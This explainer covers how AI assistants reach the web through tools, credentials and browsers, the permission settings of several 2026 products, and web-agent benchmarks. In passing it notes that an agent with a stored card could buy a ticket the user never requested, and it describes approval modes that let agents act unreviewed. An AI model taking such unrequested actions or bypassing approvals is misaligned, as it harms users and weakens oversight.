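# Whether AI systems can use the internet as a human user does, and how far that lets them reach

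## How a language model reaches the internet

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces more text. It has no network connection of its own. When an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini looks up a timetable or adds an entry to a calendar, it connects through ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness. The harness reads the model's output, sends a request to a website or service, and adds the reply to the text that the model reads next. The system's reach is everything outside the conversation that it can read, change or spend, given its tools, its credentials and what other parties allow.

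In December 2021 OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that answered questions by sending typed commands to a simple text browser. In March 2023 the company announced plugins for ChatGPT, which let the model call outside services. In October 2024 Anthropic released "computer use", which lets a model operate a desktop using screenshots. A month later it released the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to services. Browsers with built-in agents, including Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, followed in 2025.

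### One request, step by step

Suppose a user mentions that she is travelling from Leeds to London, then types, "find the cheapest refundable train ticket for Friday and put it in my calendar". The harness sends the model her request along with the earlier conversation, today's date and a list of tools. A tool is a named function with a short description and a list of its arguments. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the tool definitions go into the model's instructions as text, in a syntax the model was trained on.

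The model answers with a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run one of the functions. In simplified form it might read:

```
{"name": "web_search",
 "arguments": {"query": "refundable train Leeds to London Friday 9 October"}}
```

So far nothing has happened outside the conversation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own."

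The harness then checks the call against rules that the developer or the user has set. It may check that the arguments fit the expected format, that the site is on an approved list, and that the user has clicked to confirm an action that needs confirming. A developer who uses Anthropic's search can cap the number of searches in a turn and restrict them to chosen domains. Anthropic's *Web search tool* says that a model that exceeds the cap receives an error instead of results. Because the checks run in ordinary code, neither the model's output nor the user's prompt can override them, though a mistake in the code can make them fail. OpenAI's *Web search* guide for agents warns developers that if they leave the search tool out of the configuration, asking for a search in the prompt does not turn it on.

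If the call passes, a computer sends a network request. For some tools, this is the computer running the developer's application. For others, including web search and page fetching, it is one of Anthropic's servers, and a single request from the developer can trigger several searches before a reply comes back. A search returns a list of pages, each with its address, title and some of its content.

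The harness adds this list to the conversation and calls the model again with the tool definitions, the user's request, the model's call and the result. The model now has the names of some ticket sellers, so it writes another call, perhaps to open a rail operator's fare page. That page may not show fares until someone enters stations and a date, in which case the model writes further calls to operate a browser. Once the conversation contains several refundable fares, the model compares them and writes a call to the calendar tool with a title, a time and a price. The harness attaches the credential for the user's calendar and sends the request. The calendar service runs its own check, then either creates the entry or returns an error. When the model has no more calls to make, it writes its answer to the user.

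That answer ("the 10:15 is in your calendar") is text, like the rest of the model's output. It is true only if the harness ran the call and the calendar service accepted it, and the model's only evidence of either is what the harness returned.

The user in this example asked only for a search and a calendar entry. A task's scope is the set of systems and actions the user has authorised for it, and an AI system's reach can be much wider. If the browser is signed in to the operator's site with a payment card on file, the AI system can buy a ticket even though the user didn't ask for one.

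### Five routes to the outside

Tools that touch the internet come in great variety, but nearly all of them use one of five routes.

| Route | What the harness does | What the system can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search index | Sends a query to a search provider | Titles, extracts and stored copies of public pages | Nothing on the sites listed |
| Page fetch | Requests one web address | The text or document at that address | Usually nothing, though the request itself carries data to the site |
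| Connector | Calls a service's programming interface with the user's permission | The mail, files or events that the permission covers | Whatever the permission allows |
| Browser control | Clicks, types and scrolls in a real browser | Anything the browser can display, including pages behind a login | Anything that a button or form on those pages can do |
| Shell with network access | Runs commands on a computer | Files on the machine and any address that the network rules allow | Files, software and any service that accepts the machine's credentials |

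A search can run without touching the live web. According to AWS's *Web search*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud platform, both searching and fetching use a snapshot of the web stored on Amazon's systems by default. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, its tool uses live access by default, but developers can limit it to stored results. If a user asks for a train fare, a stored copy may contain last week's price, and the model's answer may not indicate that the price is old.

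Fetching a page is much more limited than opening it in a browser. *Web fetch*, a page in the documentation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, describes a tool that requests a page and extracts its readable text. The tool does not run JavaScript, the code many sites use to load their content, and the documentation directs users to OpenClaw's browser tool for pages behind a login. Chat assistants often work in the same way. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) left ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity out of its experiments on web agents because these assistants typically retrieved pages by simple requests and took no user-like actions. Such an assistant could read an article about rail fares but be unable to see the fares themselves.

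Even fetching a page sends information out. A web address can contain arbitrary text after the site's name, and the site's owner can record it, so requesting an address that ends in the user's home postcode gives the owner that postcode. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* limits this by refusing any address that has not already appeared in the conversation, whether from the user, another tool or an earlier search. Anthropic says that some risk remains and advises developers to consider switching the tool off where leaks are a concern. Fetching can also occasionally change things, because some confirmation links in emails take effect as soon as anything opens them.

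A connector links the assistant to a service such as mail or a calendar without using web pages. It works through the service's programming interface, a set of requests that the service accepts from other software. The calendar call in the train example uses a connector. Connectors are precise because the service defines each operation in advance, but they exist only where a service offers an interface and someone has built the link, and a small rail operator may have neither.

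Browser agents, which are AI systems that operate a web browser, fill that gap. The harness passes the model a screenshot or the contents of the page, and the model replies with an action, such as clicking a particular spot. The harness then performs the action and captures the new state of the page. Fayolle and colleagues built their test sites to require this kind of control. They counted a visit as successful only if the agent filled in a three-field form and submitted it with an identifier generated for that page and the cookie the site had issued on arrival.

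The shell, a text interface for running programs, is the widest route because it can be used for the other four. A command can fetch a page, call a programming interface or start a browser. Fayolle and colleagues recorded OpenClaw connecting both through Chrome and through a Python library for web requests. Commands can also reach mail servers, databases and other computers if the network allows it and the agent has the right credentials. A list of the agent's tools is therefore a poor guide to its reach, which depends on the network rules around the machine and the credentials stored on it.

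### Cookies, tokens and permission scopes

Most of what people do online happens inside accounts, and none of the five routes gives a system access to an account by itself. The harness or the browser also has to present a credential. Access is delegated when a system has it only because a user lent it an account, a session or a permission.

In a browser, the usual credential is a session cookie. After a user signs in, the site sends her browser a long random string, which the browser attaches to every later request to that site. The site treats whoever presents the string as the signed-in user, usually without asking again for her password or a code sent to her phone. The cookie generally doesn't restrict which of the account's functions can be used, so an agent working in a browser that holds a rail operator's cookie can view her past bookings, cancel a booking or buy a ticket, unless the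 site asks for new proof of identity.

Connectors mostly rely on a different mechanism called OAuth. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) begins with the problems of giving another application one's password. The application gets overly broad access, the user cannot limit how long that access lasts, and she can revoke it only by changing her password, which cuts off every other application too. Under OAuth, she signs in with the service itself, or with a server the service trusts, and approves the application's request there. The application then receives an access token, a string that represents specific permissions and a specific lifetime, and the service enforces both. In Hardt's example, a printing company gets access to a customer's stored photographs without learning her password. The application may also receive a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens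 as old ones expire, so a single approval can keep working long after the user has forgotten it.

A token's permissions are called permission scopes, and they can be coarse. As of November 2024, Google listed six for its calendar, the broadest of which let an application "See, edit, share, and permanently delete all the calendars you can access". Google's *Class CalendarService.ScopeConstants*, a reference page for programmers, has one scope for viewing events and another for viewing and editing them, each covering all of a user's calendars. No scope covered only adding events. The train request requires adding one event on Friday, and the narrowest scope that allowed this also let the application edit any other event.

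Google does enforce the permissions attached to an access token. In *The Google Calendar OAuth consent screen does not present the sensitive scopes*, a developer posting as Rain reported that an application could read calendar events but got an error whenever it tried to write one. The reply on Google's forum attributed the error to a token with read-only permission. A model could not have fixed this by rewording the request, because Google was refusing it.

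Anyone who has a token can usually use it, as with a cookie. Most services use "bearer" tokens, which the standard from the IETF, the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, defines in this way. A well-built connector therefore keeps the token out of the model's view. The model writes the details of the event, and the harness adds the token afterwards. Anthropic describes the same separation for tools in general, with the model receiving only a tool's description and its results. A shell offers less protection, because tokens and passwords are often stored in files that a single command can print into the conversation.

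Until late 2024, developers commonly wrote a separate connector for each pairing of an assistant with a service. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and that OpenAI and Google later adopted, replaces these connectors with a common format. The service or a third party runs a small program called a server, which lists its tools, describes each in plain language and specifies the form that a call must take. The assistant's harness passes this list to the model, sends the model's calls to the right server and returns the results to the conversation. The same calendar server can therefore work with many assistants, though it still needs a user's authorisation, usually through OAuth, to open her calendar. Because the server supplies the tool descriptions, the model may be reading text from a party that neither the user nor the assistant's maker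 controls.

### The user's browser and the provider's cloud

Two browser agents with the same model and the same request can reach very different things if one uses a browser on the user's computer and the other uses a browser on a provider's servers. The first is called "local" because of where its browser runs. Its model usually still runs in a data centre, and the agent sends the contents of pages there for the model to read.

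A local agent connects from the user's machine and shares that machine's internet address. In measurements by Fayolle and colleagues, local agents appeared under the same network as the researchers' own manual visits, while cloud agents appeared under other networks. ChatGPT Agent always connected from data-centre infrastructure in the European Union run by Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. The cloud version of Browser Use connected from 35 different networks, and that of Skyvern from 34. Fayolle and colleagues attribute this variety to residential proxies in the United States, which pass traffic through household connections. A rail operator that checked only the address would have mistaken such an agent for a person browsing from a home in the United States.

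The accounts an agent can reach also depend on which browser it uses. An extension in a person's everyday browser can use the sessions she has open, which may include her mail, her bank and her employer's systems. It can also open pages available only on her home or office network. A separate browser with an empty profile on the same computer has the same IP address but none of her sessions. A cloud browser normally starts with no logins, so the user has to sign in to the rail operator's site there or give the provider some other credential. This gives her more control over which accounts the agent can use, but the session cookie is stored on someone else's machine, and the agent can keep using it after she closes her laptop.

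## What access current assistants are given, according to their makers

Where an agent's browser runs determines which accounts the agent could use. Its maker decides how much of that access is on by default and when the agent has to stop and wait for the user. Makers publish these decisions in help pages, release notes and announcements, which are the best source on how a product is supposed to behave but can go out of date within weeks. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's remote browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments. By late November, OpenAI had rewritten the page to explain how to sign in and to list payments among the actions that need the user's confirmation.

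### Renamed and withdrawn products

Several well-known browsing products are no longer available. OpenAI folded Operator, its first browser agent, into ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now opens with a notice that this product is also unavailable. The Atlas browser lasted less than a year. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as its shutdown date.

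The replacement is ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI introduced in July. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes it as an agent that acts across a user's apps and files and can work on a task for hours. It can use the web through a cloud browser on OpenAI's computers, a browser built into the desktop app, or a Chrome extension. Since 29 September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), some paying users can also create a "dot", an always-on agent with its own cloud computer.

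The old help page for ChatGPT agent has a notice saying the product has been withdrawn, but the text below it still describes agent mode as "currently available" on five plans, with 40 messages a month for Plus subscribers. A reader who starts halfway down the page, or a search tool that extracts only that passage, would get outdated information from the maker's own website.

Claude in Chrome is Anthropic's browser agent, which runs as an extension. Its "Ask before acting" setting is now called "Manually approve", and "Act without asking" is now called "Skip all approvals", according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

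### Permissions by product

The table shows access as of late 2026, except for some entries on Perplexity's Comet, which are based on accounts from 2025. A dash means the maker's pages on permissions do not address the point.

| Product | Reading public pages | Reading private accounts | Sending or editing | Paying | Running code | Working on a schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work | Yes; the cloud browser asks before each new site by default | Connected apps, and sites the user signs in to | Yes; asks before actions that are hard to reverse | After confirmation, where the site supports it | Yes, through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Yes, at set times or when something changes in a connected app |
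| ChatGPT dots | Yes | Apps the user connects | Within limits the user defines | US Pro subscribers, after a fingerprint or face check | – | Always on |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes, except adult and pirated content | Sites where the browser is signed in | Yes; asks before entering sensitive information | Prohibited | Through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | – |
| Comet | Yes | Signed-in sites; mail and calendar if the user opts in | Yes; organisations can restrict it by site | After explicit permission | – | – |
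| OpenClaw | Yes | Anything its browser or the machine's stored credentials open | Whatever those accounts allow | Whatever those accounts allow | Yes, on the user's machine | Any schedule the machine can run |

OpenClaw's row looks different because the agent connects to the user's machine without going through a company's servers. The person who installs it decides which credentials to leave within its reach, and so sets much of the access that a maker's defaults set for other assistants.

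None of these entries applies to Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot or assistants built on Meta's Muse models. Google and Microsoft added their assistants to their existing browsers, Chrome and Edge, and each company sets its own defaults and confirmation requirements.

### Permission to open a site and permission to act

By default, ChatGPT's cloud browser asks the user before it opens a website for the first time. The user can instead let ChatGPT review each address and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or let it open any site without asking, which OpenAI advises against. ChatGPT also asks before taking actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as confirming a booking, even on a site the user has approved. For the train request described earlier, it would ask before opening the rail operator's site and again before buying a ticket.

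The desktop app works in much the same way. According to OpenAI, its built-in browser needs the user's permission before using a new site, and the activities that need confirmation include sharing personal information and making purchases. In the Chrome extension used by Codex, users can turn off the permission request for new sites, but OpenAI labels that setting "Elevated Risk".

These are statements of intent. OpenAI says that ChatGPT "is designed to request confirmation", but the cloud browser page gives no figure for how often it fails to do so. Help pages also can't show whether people read the request before they approve it.

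The newer version of the side panel in Anthropic's Claude in Chrome runs as a session of the company's Cowork agent and starts in "Automatically approve" mode. Claude continues without asking at each step, while an automatic check reviews every action for dangers such as an attempt to send private data elsewhere. If the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking at every step. A user who wants to see each action first has to choose "Manually approve". In "Skip all approvals", Claude does not pause and nothing reviews its actions.

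In every mode, Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from making purchases, creating accounts, trading investments, handling card or identity data, or modifying system files. It could find the cheapest refundable fare to London, but the user would have to buy the ticket. It always needs the user's explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information into a website.

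Perplexity gives employers much of the control over what its Comet assistant can access. Morales, in *Managing Comet Assistant permissions*, a Perplexity help page that survives in a copy outside the company's site, describes three levels of access that an organisation can set for each website. "Browser Control" lets the assistant read and act, "Read Only" lets it read, and "No Access" blocks it. Administrators can also decide whether employees may choose "Always Allow", which lets the assistant act without asking each time. Settings for individual sites override the general one, so if an administrator switches the assistant off but leaves one site on "Browser Control", the assistant can still act on that site.

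OpenAI's agents for companies can have looser rules than its consumer products. By default, a person must approve any action that writes to another service, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, but the employee who builds the agent can change this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* lists "Never ask" as one of the options. The builder can also add constraints, such as allowing the agent to send email only to addresses at one company. These constraints limit what the agent can request but don't filter the results. For example, an agent barred from searching mail for the word "confidential" can still receive a message containing it through another search.

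### Who types the password

All three companies try to keep passwords away from the model. In ChatGPT agent, the user took control of the browser, typed her password and handed control back, and OpenAI captured no screenshots while she had control. The cloud browser instead pauses and shows her a sign-in form, where she enters her password and any code sent to her phone. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, in which a page imitates a real site to steal logins. OpenAI says that the credentials go straight to the remote browser, that the model cannot see them and that ChatGPT does not store them.

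The signed-in session remains until it expires or the user clears it, so the agent can use the account in later tasks without another sign-in, even though the password is hidden from the model. The technology site Notebookcheck, which dates the sign-in form to 25 August 2026, points out that this session is on a computer at OpenAI.

OpenAI's cloud browser doesn't use the logins on the user's own device, but OpenAI's other tools can. For example, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, ChatGPT can fill out a form on the user's computer, on a site where she is already signed in.

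Claude in Chrome also works inside a browser that may already be signed in to many accounts, so often no one needs to type a password. When a site does ask for one, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* points users to the password manager 1Password, which can fill in the login without passing it to Claude. The same page warns that Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and that whatever those tabs show becomes part of the conversation. Anthropic recommends using a separate browser profile with no access to banking, health or government accounts, though this is less convenient than having the agent in one's everyday browser.

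The technology site TechSpot repeats Perplexity's answers to common questions about Comet. According to those answers, passwords and card details stay in secure storage on the user's device and never go to Perplexity's servers.

### Paying

OpenAI has moved furthest towards letting an agent spend money. It began rolling out ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, according to *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. A user saves a card once and asks her dot, the agent, to buy something. Before the dot pays, she sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card, and authorises the purchase with her face or fingerprint. The shop receives a substitute for the card number, so neither the shop nor the agent receives the real one.

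OpenAI's purchasing feature is currently limited to adult Pro subscribers in the United States with an American card. OpenAI warns that some websites may refuse purchases by agents. It also warns that a user's approval does not prove that an order went through, so the user has to look for the merchant's confirmation.

Payment companies expect this kind of approval to be usual at first. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa expected most transactions by AI shopping agents to begin with a notification asking the customer to approve the purchase. Mastercard announced a broader kind of authority for businesses. In its example, a coffee shop authorises an agent to buy web and advertising services for a campaign. This authority covers a series of purchases, and the owner might not see some of them before the money leaves the account.

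Perplexity requires explicit permission before Comet's assistant logs in or completes a purchase, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, which describes a November 2025 update. OpenAI also allows purchases with consent, but Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome from making them.

### Connected accounts and unattended work

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI expanded the range of personal accounts ChatGPT can read. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) describes a plugin for some Macs that can search a person's text messages and send new ones. In early October, OpenAI extended Finances, which connects ChatGPT to financial accounts, to free-plan users in the United States. Later that month, it let users on every plan connect Apple's iCloud mail and calendar.

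Users choose whether to connect an account from another service to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes further settings that control when ChatGPT may read a connected account and when it may act on it. These settings cannot give ChatGPT more access than the other service has granted.

Many of these connections can also work while the user is away. ChatGPT Work's scheduled tasks can use connected apps and a browser, at set times or when something changes. Since 29 September, an event in a connected app, such as new information in a channel the user has asked ChatGPT to follow, can start a task. Someone else can therefore start a task by posting in that channel.

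A dot goes a step further. Its user gives it a goal and defines what it may do on its own, and it keeps working between conversations. At launch, OpenAI did not offer dots to Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and left them off by default for large organisations. In late October it began to let some American users text their dots, which can also text first. A dot can text only its owner, and OpenAI says this gives it no access to the owner's other messages.

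A cloud browser task continues after the user closes her computer and pauses when it needs her approval. She may answer hours later on her phone, relying only on the request and what she remembers of the task.

### Where a maker's own pages disagree

Help pages can also contradict one another. On its safety page, Anthropic says that Claude asks for permission before accessing financial sites, but on a troubleshooting page it lists banking, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the categories Claude may block by default. Anthropic's permissions guide exists in at least two versions. In one, Anthropic prohibits permanent deletions, such as emptying the trash, and in the other it allows them with the user's explicit permission.

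The permissions guide says that Claude does not pause to ask in "Skip all approvals" mode, but also that granting an authorisation needs explicit permission in every mode. The guide doesn't explain how Claude would get that permission without pausing.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic changed its rules and did not update every page at once. A user cannot tell from the documents whether Claude will open her bank's website. She would have to try it, and the result would hold only for that version of the product.

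Anthropic tells users on its safety page that they remain responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf, including purchases. It also prohibits Claude from making purchases, so users' responsibility for them would matter mainly if that prohibition failed.

### The AI Agent Index

Comparing products one help page at a time gives a patchy picture. For a more systematic comparison, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) built *The AI Agent Index*, which they describe as the first public database of deployed AI agents. They used public information and correspondence with developers to record each system's components, its intended uses and how its developer managed risk. They found plenty of information about what the agents could do but much less about safety. Because they also corresponded with developers, this gap is less likely to be the result of missed web pages.

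The second edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 highly agentic and widely used products. It favors depth over breadth, and small or new agents may follow quite different practices. The information on each product falls into six categories: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with the wider web, evaluation, and safety.

The AI Agent Index's coders used the maker's description of *ChatGPT Agent* to judge how control was divided between the user and the agent, and they assigned the product three levels of autonomy. They chose level 2 because the user and the agent could pass control back and forth, level 3 because the agent could ask the user for feedback, and level 4 because it could in some cases go ahead without a reply. The entry also records that certain tasks, such as checking out a shopping cart, required the user's input, and that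 the user could stop the agent at any time.

This lets readers compare products, which the makers' own pages do not. It also shows that "autonomous" poorly describes a whole product, because the same agent may wait for its user at one step and continue without her at the next. The entry links its judgement on autonomy to an archived copy of the source, which is sensible because makers often rewrite their pages. ChatGPT agent is no longer available, so the entry now records how one company set permissions in 2025.

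An index compiled from developers' documents is limited by what those documents report. If a developer writes that users can stop an agent at any time, someone compiling the index can record that statement accurately without knowing how quickly the agent stops. The help pages described here have the same weakness as the disclosures that Casper and colleagues studied. They list in detail which actions require confirmation but include no measurements of whether the agent asks for it.

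### The privacy claim against Comet

On 27 November 2026 two Californians, Sean Libiran and Megan Martin, filed a proposed class action against Perplexity in federal court in San Francisco. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports that they allege Comet continued to collect the addresses of websites users visited even after they switched off the setting meant to prevent it. The plaintiffs say Perplexity can do this through extensions it added to Chromium, the open-source browser on which Comet is built, and that it uses the data to benefit its AI assistant.

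Libiran and Martin accuse Perplexity of breaking a federal electronic communications law and several California privacy laws, and they want an injunction and damages. No court has ruled on these allegations, and Perplexity did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The case is separate from Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over whether Comet may shop on Amazon's site.

The titles and search terms in a web address could be enough to identify an illness or a legal problem, even without a password. Libiran says he used Comet for banking and to research medical conditions, and Martin says she used it to research legal strategies in child custody proceedings.

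Perplexity's published assurances do not settle the matter. Its statement that passwords and card details stay on the user's device could be true even if page addresses went to the company. A more relevant description, in TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot*, says that Comet sends minimal context to Perplexity's servers when the assistant performs a task. The plaintiffs seek damages for American users who switched the setting off and did not open the assistant. On that description, Comet had no task for which to send these users' data.

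In September 2025 a San Francisco jury ordered Google to pay $425.7 million for allegedly collecting data from people who had turned off a tracking feature. Google has appealed. The verdict is not evidence of what Comet, Perplexity's browser, does. To find that out, someone would have to record the browser's network traffic with the setting on and then off, or a court would have to obtain Perplexity's records of what its servers received.

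## How well AI agents complete web tasks in controlled tests

Companies that make AI agents rarely report in their help pages how often the agents complete tasks correctly. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by a fixed method. A model can score very well on one benchmark and poorly on another, depending largely on how long the tasks are and how strictly they are scored.

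### How a benchmark works

Web benchmarks give an agent a task in ordinary language and a place to carry it out. Some use live websites, which are realistic but change from week to week. Others use copies of websites run by the researchers, so every agent gets the same pages, but the copies take a lot of work to build. *OS-Omni* (November 2026) runs its web tasks in a controlled setting, using Chrome or Chromium on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and the agents see only screenshots.

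*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes the rules of OSWorld, a desktop benchmark from 2024. Each task has an instruction, a saved virtual machine with certain files and windows open, and a script that inspects the machine afterwards. The agent can click, scroll, type and move windows. A run ends when the agent finishes, something crashes or the agent reaches its step limit.

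A step is one round in which the agent looks at the screen and acts. Limiting the number of steps keeps costs down but can change the score. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard published by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% of tasks with a limit of 150 steps and 13.9% with a limit of 500. GPT-5.5 completed 13% with either limit.

After the run, a grader decides whether the agent succeeded. On a copied website, a script can check the site's database, but researchers have no such access to a live website, so they need people or another AI model to judge screenshots of the run. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced an automatic judge called WebJudge for its live-web benchmark, Online-Mind2Web. WebJudge lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and labels the run a success or failure.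 Its labels matched human judgments about 85% of the time.

Finally, many benchmarks include a human baseline, which may be the share of tasks that people complete or the time they take.

### An expense claim from instruction to grade

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) describes a task in which the agent has to submit a reimbursement claim in ExpenseFlow, a clumsy expenses portal that the researchers host. The reimbursement guidelines are already open when the run starts. The agent has to read them for account codes and upload rules, find the correct amount among messy receipts, and match the purchases to emails and bank charges. The form also requires employee details that the user has not supplied, so the agent has to find them in an earlier expense report.

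While the agent is working, an email arrives that changes the claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that the agent can resolve only by asking the user. Another language model plays the user and answers only from facts the researchers gave it. The agent then reviews the claim and submits it.

The OSWorld 2.0 grader compares the final state of a task with a list of checkpoints, about 27 on average, which the agent can satisfy in any order. In one task that involved submitting a claim, Claude Opus 4.7 carried much of the evidence through to the form but lost exact details of the daily allowance and the attachments before submitting it.

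The benchmark has two scores for a run like this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, defines full completion as passing every checkpoint and the partial score as the average fraction passed. An agent that passed 25 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints would get a partial score of 93% but no credit for full completion. An accounts department would probably return a claim with two failed checkpoints, so full completion is a better guide to whether a user can hand over the whole job. Partial scores are more useful for comparing models that finish few tasks.

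### Recent scores

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks and 31 self-hosted websites. In the June 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6% of tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. By late November, the top entry on Snorkel AI's leaderboard was Claude Opus 5, which fully completed 44.3% of tasks and had a partial score of 77.7%.

The same leaderboard has a second entry for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with 31.4% and 68.3%, and no explanation for the difference. Changes to the benchmark may be the reason. Steel.dev, which sells browser infrastructure for agents and tracks their scores, notes that the June and August releases differ in both tasks and grading. Even the lower entry is well above the best result in June.

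In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% for the model of that name. This is a partial score on the tasks in the August release that work without internet access, so it isn't comparable with Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6%, which counts only fully completed tasks from the whole June set. Of the 52-point gap, 34 points are the difference between Claude Opus 4.8's own full and partial scores. The other 18 reflect both improvement in the models and changes in the tasks. OpenAI lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.2% on the offline set, but its announcement gives no full-completion figure for Astra or Claude Opus 5.

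Some newer models are not on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and compared it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a different benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. The comparison was uneven because Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113.

Online-Mind2Web is closer to everyday browsing. It has 300 tasks on 136 popular live websites, and an agent succeeds only if it meets all of a task's requirements. In 2025, Xue and colleagues had people grade six agents, and the best, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61% of the tasks. A table in *BrowserForge* (August 2026) gives a top score of 78.7%, for a web agent called Navigator. Those scores come from a small version of WebJudge, an automatic grader, while *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) follows the official procedure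 with OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge. Agents have probably improved since Operator was tested, but some of the 18-point difference could come from the change from human graders to an automatic one.

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in April 2025, tests whether an agent can find information. It has 1,266 questions, according to the site gentic.news. According to *AgentFugue* (2026), each requires a chain of searches and evidence from several documents to reach a short factual answer. The agent does not have to change anything on a website. *WebForge* (2026) gives early scores of 0.6% for GPT-4o and 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI now reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from makers' documents, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scores 88.0% working alone and 93.3% as a team of agents.

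Questions that depend on images have been harder. On *BrowseComp-V³*, a separate benchmark from February 2026, people answered 68% of questions correctly and no model scored above 40%. The models tested were older and included GPT-5.2.

*WebRetriever* (2026), the broadest of the recent live-web tests, covers 1,550 tasks on 800 websites. Human graders found that agents succeeded in 21.1% of runs on average when they only had to navigate the site, and in 11.8% when they also had to extract and combine information. The best agents did better than these averages, and some of the models were old. *WebFovea* (2026) lists a WebRetriever result of 11% for an agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

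| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | High or typical score | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 long tasks on copied sites and desktop software | Every checkpoint passes; separate partial score | 44.3% full, 77.7% partial (Claude Opus 5, Snorkel AI) | Median of about 1.6 hours per task |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 on live sites | Meeting every requirement | 78.7% (Navigator, *BrowserForge*) | People's step counts set the difficulty levels |
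| BrowseComp | 1,266 questions | Correct short answer | 93.3% (Claude Mythos 5, several agents, R&D World) | 68% on the separate BrowseComp-V³ |
| WebRetriever | 1,550 on live sites | Depends on the protocol | Averages of 21.1% and 11.8% (*WebRetriever*) | Human graders judge the runs |

### WebArena and the first OSWorld

WebArena, a benchmark from 2023, still appears in many claims about web agents. It has 812 tasks on four self-hosted web applications. *WebForge* reports that GPT-4 completed 14.4% of them and people completed 78.2%. The GPT-4 result is useful as history but is a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

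The original OSWorld has 369 tasks and a human baseline of 72.4%, according to gentic.news. In July 2025 its developers released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, after fixing more than 300 bugs. In R&D World's table, several Claude models were scoring about 85% on the corrected version by June 2026. This is higher than the human baseline, but that baseline was measured on the uncorrected tasks.

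Part of the rise came from changes to the software around the models. According to a methodology note in R&D World, the reported OSWorld scores reflect a repair to a zoom tool and an increase in a model's maximum output from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text).

OSWorld tasks are also short, typically taking a person about two minutes, so passing the human baseline does not show that an agent can complete longer tasks. Yuan and colleagues cite a score of 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified. The same model completed 20.6% of their own tasks, which take a person about 48 times as long.

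### Errors in the marking

An agent can do a task correctly and still fail the test. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The failure verdict was wrong in 15.3% of the runs. Usually the agent had done the task but the grader had rejected the result, though in some cases the task was impossible.

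Auditors found wrong verdicts in 21.7% of the WebArena sample and 17.5% of the OSWorld sample. In one WebArena run, the grader failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The auditors found no wrong verdicts in the sample from WorkArena, an office-software benchmark that checks database records directly.

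If a benchmark reported 60% success, but the agent had actually completed 15% of the tasks marked as failures, the true success rate would be 66%. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they could not tell how many tasks were wrongly marked as passed, which would lower the figure.

Generous graders and easy tasks can inflate benchmark scores. Developers had claimed success rates of nearly 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses 15 live websites. Xue and colleagues built a crude agent that typed a query into Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from another benchmark, Online-Mind2Web.

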